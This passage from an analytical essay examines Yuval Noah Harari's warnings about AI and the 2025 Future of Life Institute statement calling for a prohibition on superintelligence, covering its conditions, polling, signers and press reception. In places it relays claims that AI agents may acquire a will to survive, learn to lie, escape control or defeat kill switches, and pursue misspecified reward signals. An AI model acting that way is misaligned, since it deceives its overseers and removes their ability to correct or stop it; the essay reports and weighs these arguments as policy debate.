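# Yuval Noah Harari and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

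## Harari's warnings about AI before October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement whose signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and until the public wants it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it and added a short comment based on an argument he had been making since 2023.

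Harari is a professor of history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of humankind, and later wrote *Homo Deus*, about the future of the species, and *Nexus* (2024), about information networks. He bases his argument about AI on his account of history and draws little on computer science. He argues that humans dominate the planet because they can cooperate in very large numbers, and that strangers cooperate because they believe the same stories about gods, nations, money and law.

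FLI was founded in 2014. Its president is Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and AI researcher, and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder. FLI's press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the website now dates it March 2026), describes the institute's work as steering transformative technologies toward benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks.

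The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not qualify, nor would a system that does most office work about as well as a competent employee. The definition depends only on performance, so a system would not have to be conscious to meet it. On the day of the release, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence more loosely as AI vastly more capable than humans.

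### Elites, data and obedient machines, 2017–2018

In *Homo Deus* Harari treated AI mostly as an economic problem. The excerpt *The rise of the useless class* (2017) argues that organisms are algorithms shaped by natural selection, and that a calculation gives the same result whether carbon or silicon performs it, so there are no grounds for saying that machines will never match some human ability. An AI could replace a taxi driver or a cardiologist without resembling a whole person, because each job uses a narrow range of human skills and the machine only has to be better at those. Harari expected a "useless class" of unemployable people, and thought that wealth and power might be concentrated in a tiny elite that owned the algorithms.

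Harari mentioned superintelligence only near the end of the excerpt, where he credited the warning about it to thinkers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He retold a popular scenario in which a corporation asks the first superintelligence to calculate pi, and the machine wipes out humanity and turns the known universe into a computer to do it. Another passage is closer to what he would argue later. He pointed out that the law already treats corporations as persons that can own property and sue, and that it might soon treat algorithms the same way. An algorithm could then own a venture-capital fund and obey no human master.

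The Carnegie Council published Harari's February 2017 talk in New York about his book *Homo Deus* under the same title. He told the audience that *Homo sapiens* would very likely disappear within a century or two because people would upgrade themselves into something else. He dismissed the film scenario in which robots come and kill everyone. He also worried that a state that no longer needed the masses would lose a reason to look after them. Even Hitler and Stalin, he said, built schools and hospitals because they needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers.

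The other half of the talk was about authority, which Harari said had moved from God to human feelings and was now moving to data. His example was Amazon's Kindle, which already recorded which pages a reader read slowly and where the reader gave up. With face recognition and biometric sensors added, Amazon could learn how each sentence affected the reader's blood pressure, and from that how to manipulate the reader's emotions.

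In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Harari (2018) described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Twentieth-century dictators, he argued, gathered all information in one place, where nobody could process it fast enough, and this hurt the Soviet economy. Machine learning improves with more data, so centralizing information could become an advantage. A government that ignored privacy and put a billion people's records into one database would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy. Harari imagined North Koreans wearing bracelets that registered anger when they looked at a picture of Kim Jong Un.

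In this essay, Harari wrote that people should fear AI because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel." He called it "a tool and a weapon". He did expect people to let algorithms decide what they should study or whom they should marry, but willingly, because they would have learned to trust the advice. Six years later, he said nearly the opposite about whether AI would obey.

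### The "operating system" argument, 2023

Ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the *New York Times* ran an essay by Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (Mollman, 2023) summarised it for *Fortune*. The three writers called the algorithms that select posts on social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, and said humanity had lost, since Americans could no longer agree on who had won their elections. They called tools like GPT-4 the second contact, and argued that because these tools had mastered language, they could hack the operating system of civilization. They added that by 2028 humans might no longer be running the US presidential race, in a passage excerpted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *AI Devouring Human Culture* (2023). They proposed no particular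 law, but wanted leaders to buy time for nineteenth-century institutions to catch up.

A month later, Harari set out the argument in full in *The Economist*. *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* begins with what institutions are made of. Harari argues that people created human rights and gods by telling stories and writing laws and scriptures, since rights are not in our DNA and gods are not physical objects. Money, more than 90% of which is only information on computers, also holds its value because people believe what bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency promoters tell them about it.

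Harari contrasted AI with the printing press and the radio, which spread ideas that people had already had. The AI tools of 2023 could produce new text, images and melodies. They began by imitating human work, but he predicted that they would later create things no human had. He concluded that if institutions consist of language, a machine that is better than most people at producing language can alter institutions from the inside, without soldiers or robots. In a talk that same month, which The Singju Post transcribed as *AI and the Future of Humanity*, Harari granted that AI showed no trace of consciousness and was still poor at moving around the physical world, but said it needed neither consciousness nor physical skill to threaten civilization.

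Harari used the QAnon cult as an example. Followers of this American conspiracy movement gathered around anonymous online messages known as "q drops" and interpreted them as a sacred text. As far as anyone knew, people had written all of the messages, and bots had only helped to spread them. Harari suggested that future cults might revere texts written by a machine. He remarked that religions have always claimed a non-human source for their holy books, and that this might soon be true.

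Harari worried more about AI forming intimate relationships with people than about it writing scripture. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but was more interested in Lemoine's willingness to risk a lucrative job for a chatbot. He also argued that people gain nothing by trying to change a bot's declared political opinions, while the bot can keep refining its message until they give way. Harari described democracy as a conversation, which cannot survive if citizens are unable to tell whether they are talking to a human. He proposed a legal requirement for AI to disclose that it is AI, and safety checks before release like those for new drugs.

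The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing at Econlib, took the danger seriously but rejected the remedy. He argued that a state that controls AI is more likely to use it against disobedient citizens than to protect them, and that the risk is lower if many people and institutions share the technology. A reader of his post disputed the argument behind the warning. The reader wrote that political text was never scarce, because millions of people produce it daily for free, but that attention is scarce and a bot has no obvious way to get any. Another reader answered that scammers already spend weeks building trust with strangers by text message, and that a chatbot could do this to far more people at far lower cost.

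The point about attention weakens part of Harari's case. Writing a scripture is easy, but getting anyone to revere it takes followers, rituals and luck, which the essay barely discusses. The point does less damage to his argument about intimacy, because a person who confides in a chatbot every evening is already giving it their attention. Harari's case is therefore weakest in its most vivid examples, machine-written holy books and floods of fake news, and stronger where it depends on long private conversation.

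### From tool to agent

At the CogX Festival in London in September 2023, Harari called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", as Taylor reported in *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (2023). He contrasted it with the atom bomb, which cannot decide anything; a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He also compared AI to an alien species that might cure cancer but would also take away humanity's power over the world, except that this one was coming from California. He wanted governments to deny bots freedom of speech, forbid them to pose as humans, and tax large AI investments to pay for regulation.

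He also told the CogX audience that people "can't just stop the development of technology", and urged developers to separate building a system from deploying it. His remark is in some tension with the 2023 pause letter, which he had signed six months earlier and which called on laboratories to stop training their largest models. Perhaps he thought a short pause was feasible but a lasting halt was not. His own proposals that year mostly concerned what companies release to the public.

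By the time of *Nexus*, Harari had stopped calling AI a tool. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with Nathan Gardels of *Noema* magazine, he said that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent." The owner of a printing press decides what to print and the owner of a bomb decides which city to hit, he said, but an AI starts to make such choices itself and will eventually choose which new AIs to develop. He tied this to unpredictability, arguing that if designers can anticipate everything a system will do, it is not AI, and so safety mechanisms that they settle in advance cannot be enough.

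Harari cited social media as evidence that AI is an agent. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube set their algorithms the goal of increasing the time people spent on their sites. The algorithms learned to spread hate, fear and greed, which held attention best, though nobody had programmed them to do so. The case shows a system producing a harmful result that its makers never intended. It is less convincing as proof of agency, since the companies chose the goal and could have chosen another. Harari uses "agent" broadly enough to include a recommendation algorithm or a bank's loan-scoring program, neither of which pursues plans of its own in the way the word usually suggests.

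Harari called the Terminator image of AI misleading and compared AI to a lawyer instead. Any lion is stronger than the best tax lawyer in the United States if they meet in the savannah, but inside the American legal system the lawyer is more powerful than all the lions in the world, because the lawyer knows which levers to press. He argued that AI would gain power in the same way, as "AI bureaucrats" inside banks, armies, hospitals and media companies. He considered the systems of 2024 narrow, calling them idiots outside their own fields, and compared ChatGPT to an amoeba whose dinosaur equivalent might arrive by 2040 or 2050. But he thought that the spread of even narrow systems would make a kill switch useless, because an operator can shut down one faulty program but nobody can shut down every army and health service at once, just as the coal companies could not have stopped the Industrial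 Revolution.

The change in Harari's views since 2018 is clearest in what he said about dictators. In the *Atlantic* essay, he argued that AI would help them, and the danger was that a few people would control the machines completely. By the 2024 *Noema* interview, he still described that hypothesis as a prominent one, but he doubted that even dictators could keep such control. He argued that a centralised system has no good way of correcting the machine's mistakes. He also argued that autocrats have always had more to fear from powerful subordinates than from democratic revolutions, citing the dozens of Roman emperors who were killed, overthrown or manipulated by generals, governors and relatives. An AI would be another such subordinate, and it would have only one paranoid ruler to manipulate.

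### What he had already signed

Harari's name was on three collective documents about AI before the October statement. The first was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, two days before the *New York Times* essay. Computing, in *1000 researchers, CEOs*, listed him among the early signers with Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signers said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The Decoder, in *The AI pause group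 is back with another warning about superintelligence*, later judged that the letter had no effect on the pace of the industry.

The second document, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), was a paper with 25 authors, most of them computer scientists. *Science* published its final form in May 2024. The paper contains much more technical and legal detail than Harari's own essays. For instance, it explains that something like his social media story might recur in stronger systems because the reward signal developers use in training usually fails to capture everything they want. A system can therefore satisfy the letter of its goal but miss the intention.

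They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications at the time dealt with safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted developers of the most powerful systems to carry the burden of proof by making "safety cases", as aviation companies do. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence and falsifiable claims, that a system's risks will stay within acceptable limits. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. They wanted strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reached set levels of capability, and to relax if progress slowed, so that people who disagreed about how fast AI would advance could still agree on the policy.

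The third came a month before the superintelligence statement. On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for international limits on AI at the United Nations in New York. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research center at UC Berkeley organised it. More than 200 people had signed, according to their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signers urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses and behaviours that should never be permitted, and to enforce them. The campaign left the choice of lines to later negotiation. The website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Harari as a signatory. Its examples of red lines include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and letting AI systems pass as human, the practice he had wanted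 to outlaw in 2023.

Harari wrote a comment for the red-lines call too. He repeated that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and added that it could "escape our control", an ability he had not attributed to it in 2018. Neither the red-lines call nor the two earlier documents asked for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, as the statement he signed in October did.

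## What the statement says and what Harari added

The statement is a single thirty-word sentence. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and superintelligence also has "strong public buy-in".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) placed a short paragraph of context above the sentence. It first praises AI tools, then notes that many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. FLI says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a view is widely held, and knows that others know it too. People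 who privately oppose superintelligence may keep quiet if they think they are alone, and a long public list of names gives them less reason to.

### What the prohibition covers

The signers want to stop development, whereas Harari's own proposals in 2023 had mostly concerned release. Under a rule about release, a company could still build a superintelligence and study it in its laboratory. A rule about development is hard to apply because nobody knows for certain what a training run will produce until it is over. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, interpreted it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about, which would allow ordinary AI products to continue. He added that if the statement's loudest critics were right that superintelligence was still years away,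 a reasonable version of the rule would hardly affect anyone until then. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a substantial chance. The 2023 pause letter's threshold, systems more powerful than GPT-4, was cruder but easier to apply.

FLI also published two definitions of superintelligence. In the press release, Hardin defined it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The definition on the statement's page is stricter, because it requires AI to outperform humans "significantly" and at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Under the press release's definition, a system could count as superintelligence if it beat every human at mathematics, programming, law, medical diagnosis and most other mental work, even if it remained poor at running a company or learning an unfamiliar job. The same system might not count under the statement's definition. The looser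 definition would therefore bring the prohibition into force earlier, perhaps by years.

The people on the list signed the statement, so its stricter definition is the one to use. That definition has a weakness too, because a company could deny for a long time that its system qualified by pointing to some task that people still did better.

### The two conditions and what is missing

The words "not lifted before" make the conditions necessary but not sufficient. If scientists agreed and the public approved, governments could end the prohibition, but the sentence doesn't require them to.

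The first condition is also stricter than it looks, because scientists must agree that development *will* be safe. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition including FLI released in March 2026, includes both conditions but requires only consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", according to the text on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. A researcher might believe that a careful team could build a safe system but doubt that companies in a race would be careful enough. That researcher could accept that the declaration's condition was met, but not the statement's.

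Neither version specifies which scientists count or how many of them must agree. A UN-backed scientific panel on AI now exists, and in September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", but the signers did not ask any such body to judge. Reaching consensus is also difficult in practice, because researchers may need to study systems close to the threshold before they can agree about what lies beyond it. Dean Ball, a critic of the statement whom thezvi quotes, could not see how existing research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe", though the statement does not demand proof. In thezvi's view, nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

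The condition of "strong public buy-in" is even vaguer. The signers do not explain whether "strong" means 55% or 80% support, in which countries it would be needed, or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would establish it.

The statement does not name anyone who would enforce the prohibition, or any penalty for breaking it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he thought the sentence was common sense, and acknowledged that it was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". FLI later proposed its own measures. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), by then FLI's president and chief executive, urged every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement,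 in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Nobody endorsed these measures by signing in 2025, and their absence from the statement became the main point of dispute between its critics and its defenders.

### Russell's reading

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had also signed the pause letter, described the proposal in milder terms. In his comment for the press release, he wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction.

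His description suits the first condition. A company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. The rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and the 2023 paper that Harari co-signed proposed the same for developers of powerful AI. But the statement also requires public buy-in, so the prohibition would stand for as long as the public did not want a superintelligence, even if every scientist considered it safe. The signers also want to prevent superintelligence from being built in the first place, whereas drug companies may make and test a medicine before approval.

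FLI did not share Russell's caution about the word "ban". Tegmark said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it", and FLI titled its next newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The word is fair if one adds that the signers set conditions for lifting the ban.

### Harari's comment: the operating system

In his two-sentence comment, Harari writes that superintelligence "would likely break the very operating system of human civilization". He also calls it "completely unnecessary" and recommends "building controllable AI tools to help real people today", which he thinks would deliver AI's benefits far more reliably and safely.

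The first claim comes from his 2023 argument about language and institutions, which did not depend on superintelligence. He made that argument about GPT-4 and repeated it in Davos in January 2026, in a talk the World Economic Forum published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He told the audience that AI was already better than many people at putting words in order, and so "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law, books and religion. If he is right, the damage could come from systems that the statement does not cover.

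In one sense the claim still follows, since a stronger machine can presumably do whatever a weaker one can, but that gives no reason to draw the line at superintelligence. The discussion after the Davos talk contains the beginnings of one. Harari said that at present humans "still think better", and asked how politics would work once AIs had created a financial system too complex for any human to understand. People have some chance of repairing the damage machines do to their laws and markets only as long as they can follow what the machines are doing. This may be why he wrote "break" in 2025 where he had written "hack" in 2023. This argument is better than the one in his comment, but an AI could baffle every economist and regulator while remaining worse than people at many other tasks, so the danger he describes would begin below the statement's threshold.

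Harari gives less support for the word "likely". A machine that can break institutions might never do so, and he gives no reason in the comment to expect that it would. At Davos he said that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. He compared leaders who want AI to fight their wars to the king of the Britons, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against the Picts and the Scots and then lost the country to them. But the mercenaries had their own ambitions, and Harari needs to show that an AI would too. The 2023 paper's point about imperfect reward signals is stronger support for his claim, because it does not depend on the AI having any ambition.

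### Whether superintelligence is unnecessary

Whether superintelligence is necessary depends on what people want from AI. At Davos, Harari mentioned AI doctors and AI teachers among the benefits, and neither has to outperform all humans at nearly everything. An AI that diagnosed illness as well as a good specialist and cost almost nothing to consult would help many people. His claim is plausible for benefits of this kind.

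Some of the benefits that people hope for are larger. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a national poll released with the statement, asked Americans about possible reasons to develop "superhuman AI". 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Tools might achieve these things too, but more slowly or not at all, and some people now ill would die waiting. Harari does not discuss this harm. He might answer that it is small beside the risk of losing control, which is a reasonable position, but then he would be arguing that superintelligence is too dangerous rather than that nobody needs it.

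Harari's phrase "completely unnecessary" is also hard to reconcile with the statement, because there is little point in setting conditions for allowing superintelligence if it offers nothing that tools cannot. The actor Stephen Fry and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore sided with Harari in their comments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wrote instead about what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The statement is loose enough that both people who never want superintelligence and people who want it later can sign it.

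### Tools from a man who says AI is an agent

Harari's recommendation of "controllable AI tools" is harder to reconcile with his other views. In 2024 he had said that AI is an agent and not a tool, and he opened his Davos talk with the same point three months after the statement. He said that people decide whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but AI is a knife that can decide for itself. Later in the session he called the belief that we can just use AI systems as tools "the big mistake".

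Harari's comment uses the vocabulary of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI titled a December 2024 newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI* (artificial general intelligence), and Hardin's press release promotes "controllable AI tools" for specific problems in health, energy and education. FLI treats tools and autonomous agents as alternatives that a company can choose between. On the most charitable reading, Harari does too. His claim that AI is an agent is then consistent with his recommendation of tools, because the first describes what companies are building now and the second asks them to build something else.

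Harari's comments on agents leave little room for this reading. He counted even Facebook's recommendation algorithm as an agent, and he would not call a fully predictable system AI. By that standard, a fully controllable AI tool is nearly a contradiction. His AI doctors and teachers are not tools either, since at Davos he presented them as "AI immigrants" with doubtful loyalties. A patient who talks to an AI doctor for years is also in the kind of long, intimate relationship with a machine that worried him most in 2023.

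The comment makes more sense if the important word is "controllable" rather than "tools". Harari would then be recommending systems with limited jobs and powers, which people can correct or switch off, even if the systems make some decisions by themselves. Such systems are plausibly safer than a superintelligence, but his 2024 argument against kill switches applies to them too, because each one might be controllable while all of them together were not. His comment does not address that problem, and a prohibition on superintelligence would not solve it.

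### The poll

FLI presented its poll as evidence that the public had not given its consent. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that closely resembles the statement's strict definition. The description mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and added that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks. The results therefore show what people thought just after reading this description, which may differ from what they thought beforehand.

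The headline figure was that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 30% who said it should never be developed and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. (The article discloses that FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Many accounts blurred the two groups. Fortune (2025), for instance, reported that 64% agreed superintelligence should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, omitting that 30% said it should never be developed.

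The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reported that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Only 5% wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", a group FLI described as supporting the status quo.

Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He evidently subtracted the 5% from 100. The published figures show who is in the other 95%. The 11% and the 4% in the table come from subtraction.

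| View on developing superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | about 4% |

Tegmark's 95% thus includes people with no clear view and about one adult in nine who would let companies go ahead as they do with any other product. The figure that supports the statement is 64%. The poll does not show that 95% oppose a race, though one can argue that neither group asked for one.

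Even the 5% figure depends on how the question was asked. When respondents rated several approaches separately, 39% of people who use AI daily supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who work in AI or machine learning. Some of these AI workers must also have supported heavy regulation, since it was the most popular approach in their group. Such overlaps suggest that some of the 73% do not hold their view firmly.

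The poll is fairly clear on the statement's second condition, at least for the United States. Bryson Gillette classed only 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI. Among the people who knew most about what current AI can do, 72% were not bought in, compared with 49% of those who knew least. The poll also helps explain why FLI cared about common knowledge, because 67% of adults expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway. Aguirre exaggerated when he said in the press release that FLI had asked "humanity", since it had asked only Americans.

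### How many people signed

Early news reports gave low signature counts, such as the 1,300 in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. By the evening of 22 October 2025, FLI was announcing more than 15,000. The count was 32,214 when thezvi wrote about the statement, passed 50,000 according to the Center for AI Safety, and reached almost 65,000 in FLI's October newsletter.

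FLI's later figures conflict. In late July 2026, the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Elsewhere on its website, FLI gave a total of 134,015 in June, the same number it had shown in February. A live count would almost certainly have changed in four months. The entry with the higher number also dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month too early. FLI has not explained the difference, which might come from signatures gathered by partner organisations or from entries it later filtered out. The lower figure is safer to cite because it appears on the statement's own page and fits the growth FLI reported in the first weeks.

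## How the unusual list of signers was received

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* said the statement had the broadest group of signers of any open letter about AI safety to date. The table lists some of the names in Hardin's press release.

| Group | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Nobel laureates | Daron Acemoğlu, John C. Mather, Frank Wilczek (and Hinton) |
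| National security | Mike Mullen, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser |
| Religious leaders | Evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI |
| Business and politics | Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Richard Branson; former Irish president Mary Robinson |
| Artists and royals | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am; Prince Harry and Meghan |
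| Conservative broadcasters | Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide who hosts the podcast *War Room*; Glenn Beck, a radio host and the founder of Blaze Media |

The heads of the main US AI laboratories did not sign. According to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but had not expected them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and felt they had to keep going so that nobody overtook them.

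In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but did not commit them to any particular action. Signing the 2025 statement would have meant supporting a ban on superintelligence, which several of their companies were openly trying to build, so their absence doesn't show that they had stopped worrying about extinction.

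### Harari beside Bannon and Beck

Many conservative Christians would have been surprised to see Harari on a list with Bannon and Beck. Conservative Christian writers had for years treated him as a prophet of transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome sickness, ageing and death. They also linked him to the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, and to its "Great Reset", a pandemic recovery programme that many on the right regard as a plan for elites to control everyone else.

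Mind Matters' *A Great Reset Historian Muses on What To Do With "Useless" People* (2022) introduced Harari as a transhumanist and "a key advisor" to the World Economic Forum. The evangelical commentators Stonestreet and Leander (2022) ranked him among the most "misguided thinkers of the last 10 years". The Daily Declaration, an Australian Christian site, called him "about as bad as it gets" in *Beware the Pernicious Ideas of Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). The subtitle of Christ Over All's *Yuval Harari* is "Getting to Know the Enemy (of Humanity)".

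Some of this criticism mistakes his warnings for wishes. Stonestreet and Leander quoted his 2020 Davos remark that humans are now "hackable animals". The World Economic Forum published that speech as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), and summarised it as saying that technology might divide the world into wealthy elites and exploited "data colonies". But the mistake is understandable, because Harari often describes frightening futures in a neutral tone.

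In 2023 Steve Bannon's imprint, War Room Books, published *Dark Aeon*, Joe Allen's attack on transhumanism. In *Musk, Harari, and AI*, Muehlenberg (2025) quotes Allen's complaint that people "hate on Harari like he's cooking up nanobots in his basement". Allen wrote that Harari "doesn't exactly promote radical technology", and certainly not as Elon Musk does, but added that Harari often sounds like a true believer in lectures.

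Bannon had attacked transhumanism on *War Room* in February 2021 as "a religion of the technocratic elite", but he had also called Harari's *Homo Deus* "absolutely brilliant" and told people to get it, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*. He seems to have read the book as a guide to what his enemies were planning. He has made no known comment on sharing the list with Harari.

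Beck did comment. He and Harari had talked in a friendly radio interview, *Will the Next Big Revolution Create a Worthless Class of Humans?* (2017), eight years before both men signed the call to stop one kind of AI development. In the interview, Beck said that he disagreed with Harari on "some major fundamental issues" but that *Homo Deus* showed what was coming, and he advised religious listeners to read past the parts they found agonizing. Harari told him that "you cannot just stop all research in artificial intelligence", and that people could only influence what they did with it.

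Beck had since become more suspicious. In a July 2023 segment, *THIS decades-old prediction sounds EXACTLY like the World Economic Forum's agenda*, he attacked elites who regard ordinary people as a "useless class". Harari made the phrase famous, although the summary on Beck's website does not name him. In *What slavery of the future actually looks like*, an undated conversation on his own network, Blaze Media, Beck said that people should pay attention to Harari but not take "any final solutions from him".

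A few hours after the statement came out, Beck interviewed Tegmark on the radio (*Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*). He read out some of the names and stopped at Harari's, which he called "mind-boggling". Tegmark answered that the signers were really choosing between a future for people and a future for machines, and that an alien attack would unite the same people. Beck told his listeners that he disagreed with many of the signers "on almost everything", and urged them to sign too.

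Harari's signature did little to improve his reputation on Beck's programme. Three and a half weeks later, the blurb for a podcast episode on biblical giants, The Glenn Beck Program's *The RETURN of a Hidden Biblical Alien Race?* (2025), named him as one of the futurists who "openly declare the end of humanity". In January 2026, a Christian blogger attacked his latest Davos talk in Prophecy Update's *Yuval Harari's Fantasy WEF AI Presentation* (2026), calling him a transhumanist and accusing him of making a case for eventually granting AI personhood. That accusation seems at odds with the talk, in which Harari compared AIs to immigrants of doubtful loyalty. Neither the blurb nor the blog post shows any softening towards him, though one blog is thin evidence about conservatives in general.

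### The press and the plan to stigmatise the race

Reporters were mostly interested in the mix of names. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) named Bannon and Beck in its first sentence and Hinton and Bengio in its second. Gizmodo described an "eclectic group" and was one of the outlets that quoted Harari's comment. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* called the signers "one of the most unusual coalitions imaginable".

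Reporters took less care with the statement's text than with its list of signers. The signers asked only for a ban on developing superintelligence, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described a ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might cover much ordinary AI research.

CBS News saw the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Donald Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer saw further evidence of concern among the religious right and noted that Moore had been one of Trump's earliest supporters. It contrasted the signers with two Trump officials. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and David Sacks, the White House AI czar, had accused Anthropic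 of "fear-mongering" a week before.

Tegmark told CBS News that it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government "just steps in". Recruiting Trump's supporters makes sense given that goal, because the administration might listen to broadcasters whose audiences vote for it even if it ignores computer scientists. Tegmark also said that earlier arguments about AI had been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now become mainstream.

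On Beck's show, Tegmark used human cloning to explain how stigma could work. Cloning talented people could be very profitable, he said, but after a public debate in the 1970s it became so shameful that nobody did it. Beck asked whether someone in China had. Tegmark said yes, and that the Chinese government had jailed him. They were probably thinking of He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos but did not clone anyone. His case supports Tegmark's argument by suggesting that China will punish a scientist for crossing such a line. But it also shows that stigma did not stop a determined person, and with superintelligence a single success might be enough. AI companies also have far more money at stake than anybody had in cloning.

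Tegmark rejected the argument that competition with China makes a halt impossible. He distinguished a race for economic and military dominance from a "suicide race" to build something that neither country could control. The United States and the Soviet Union competed hard for dominance, he said, but avoided nuclear war without trusting each other, because each knew that war would be suicide and that the other knew it too. This is common knowledge of the kind FLI wants, but between governments. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because after 1945 nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon would do to a city, whereas many people in government and industry doubt that a superintelligence would escape control.

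### The dispute with Dean Ball

The most substantial criticism came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan. His criticism and the replies to it appeared mostly in short public posts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, collected and partly paraphrased them while arguing against Ball.

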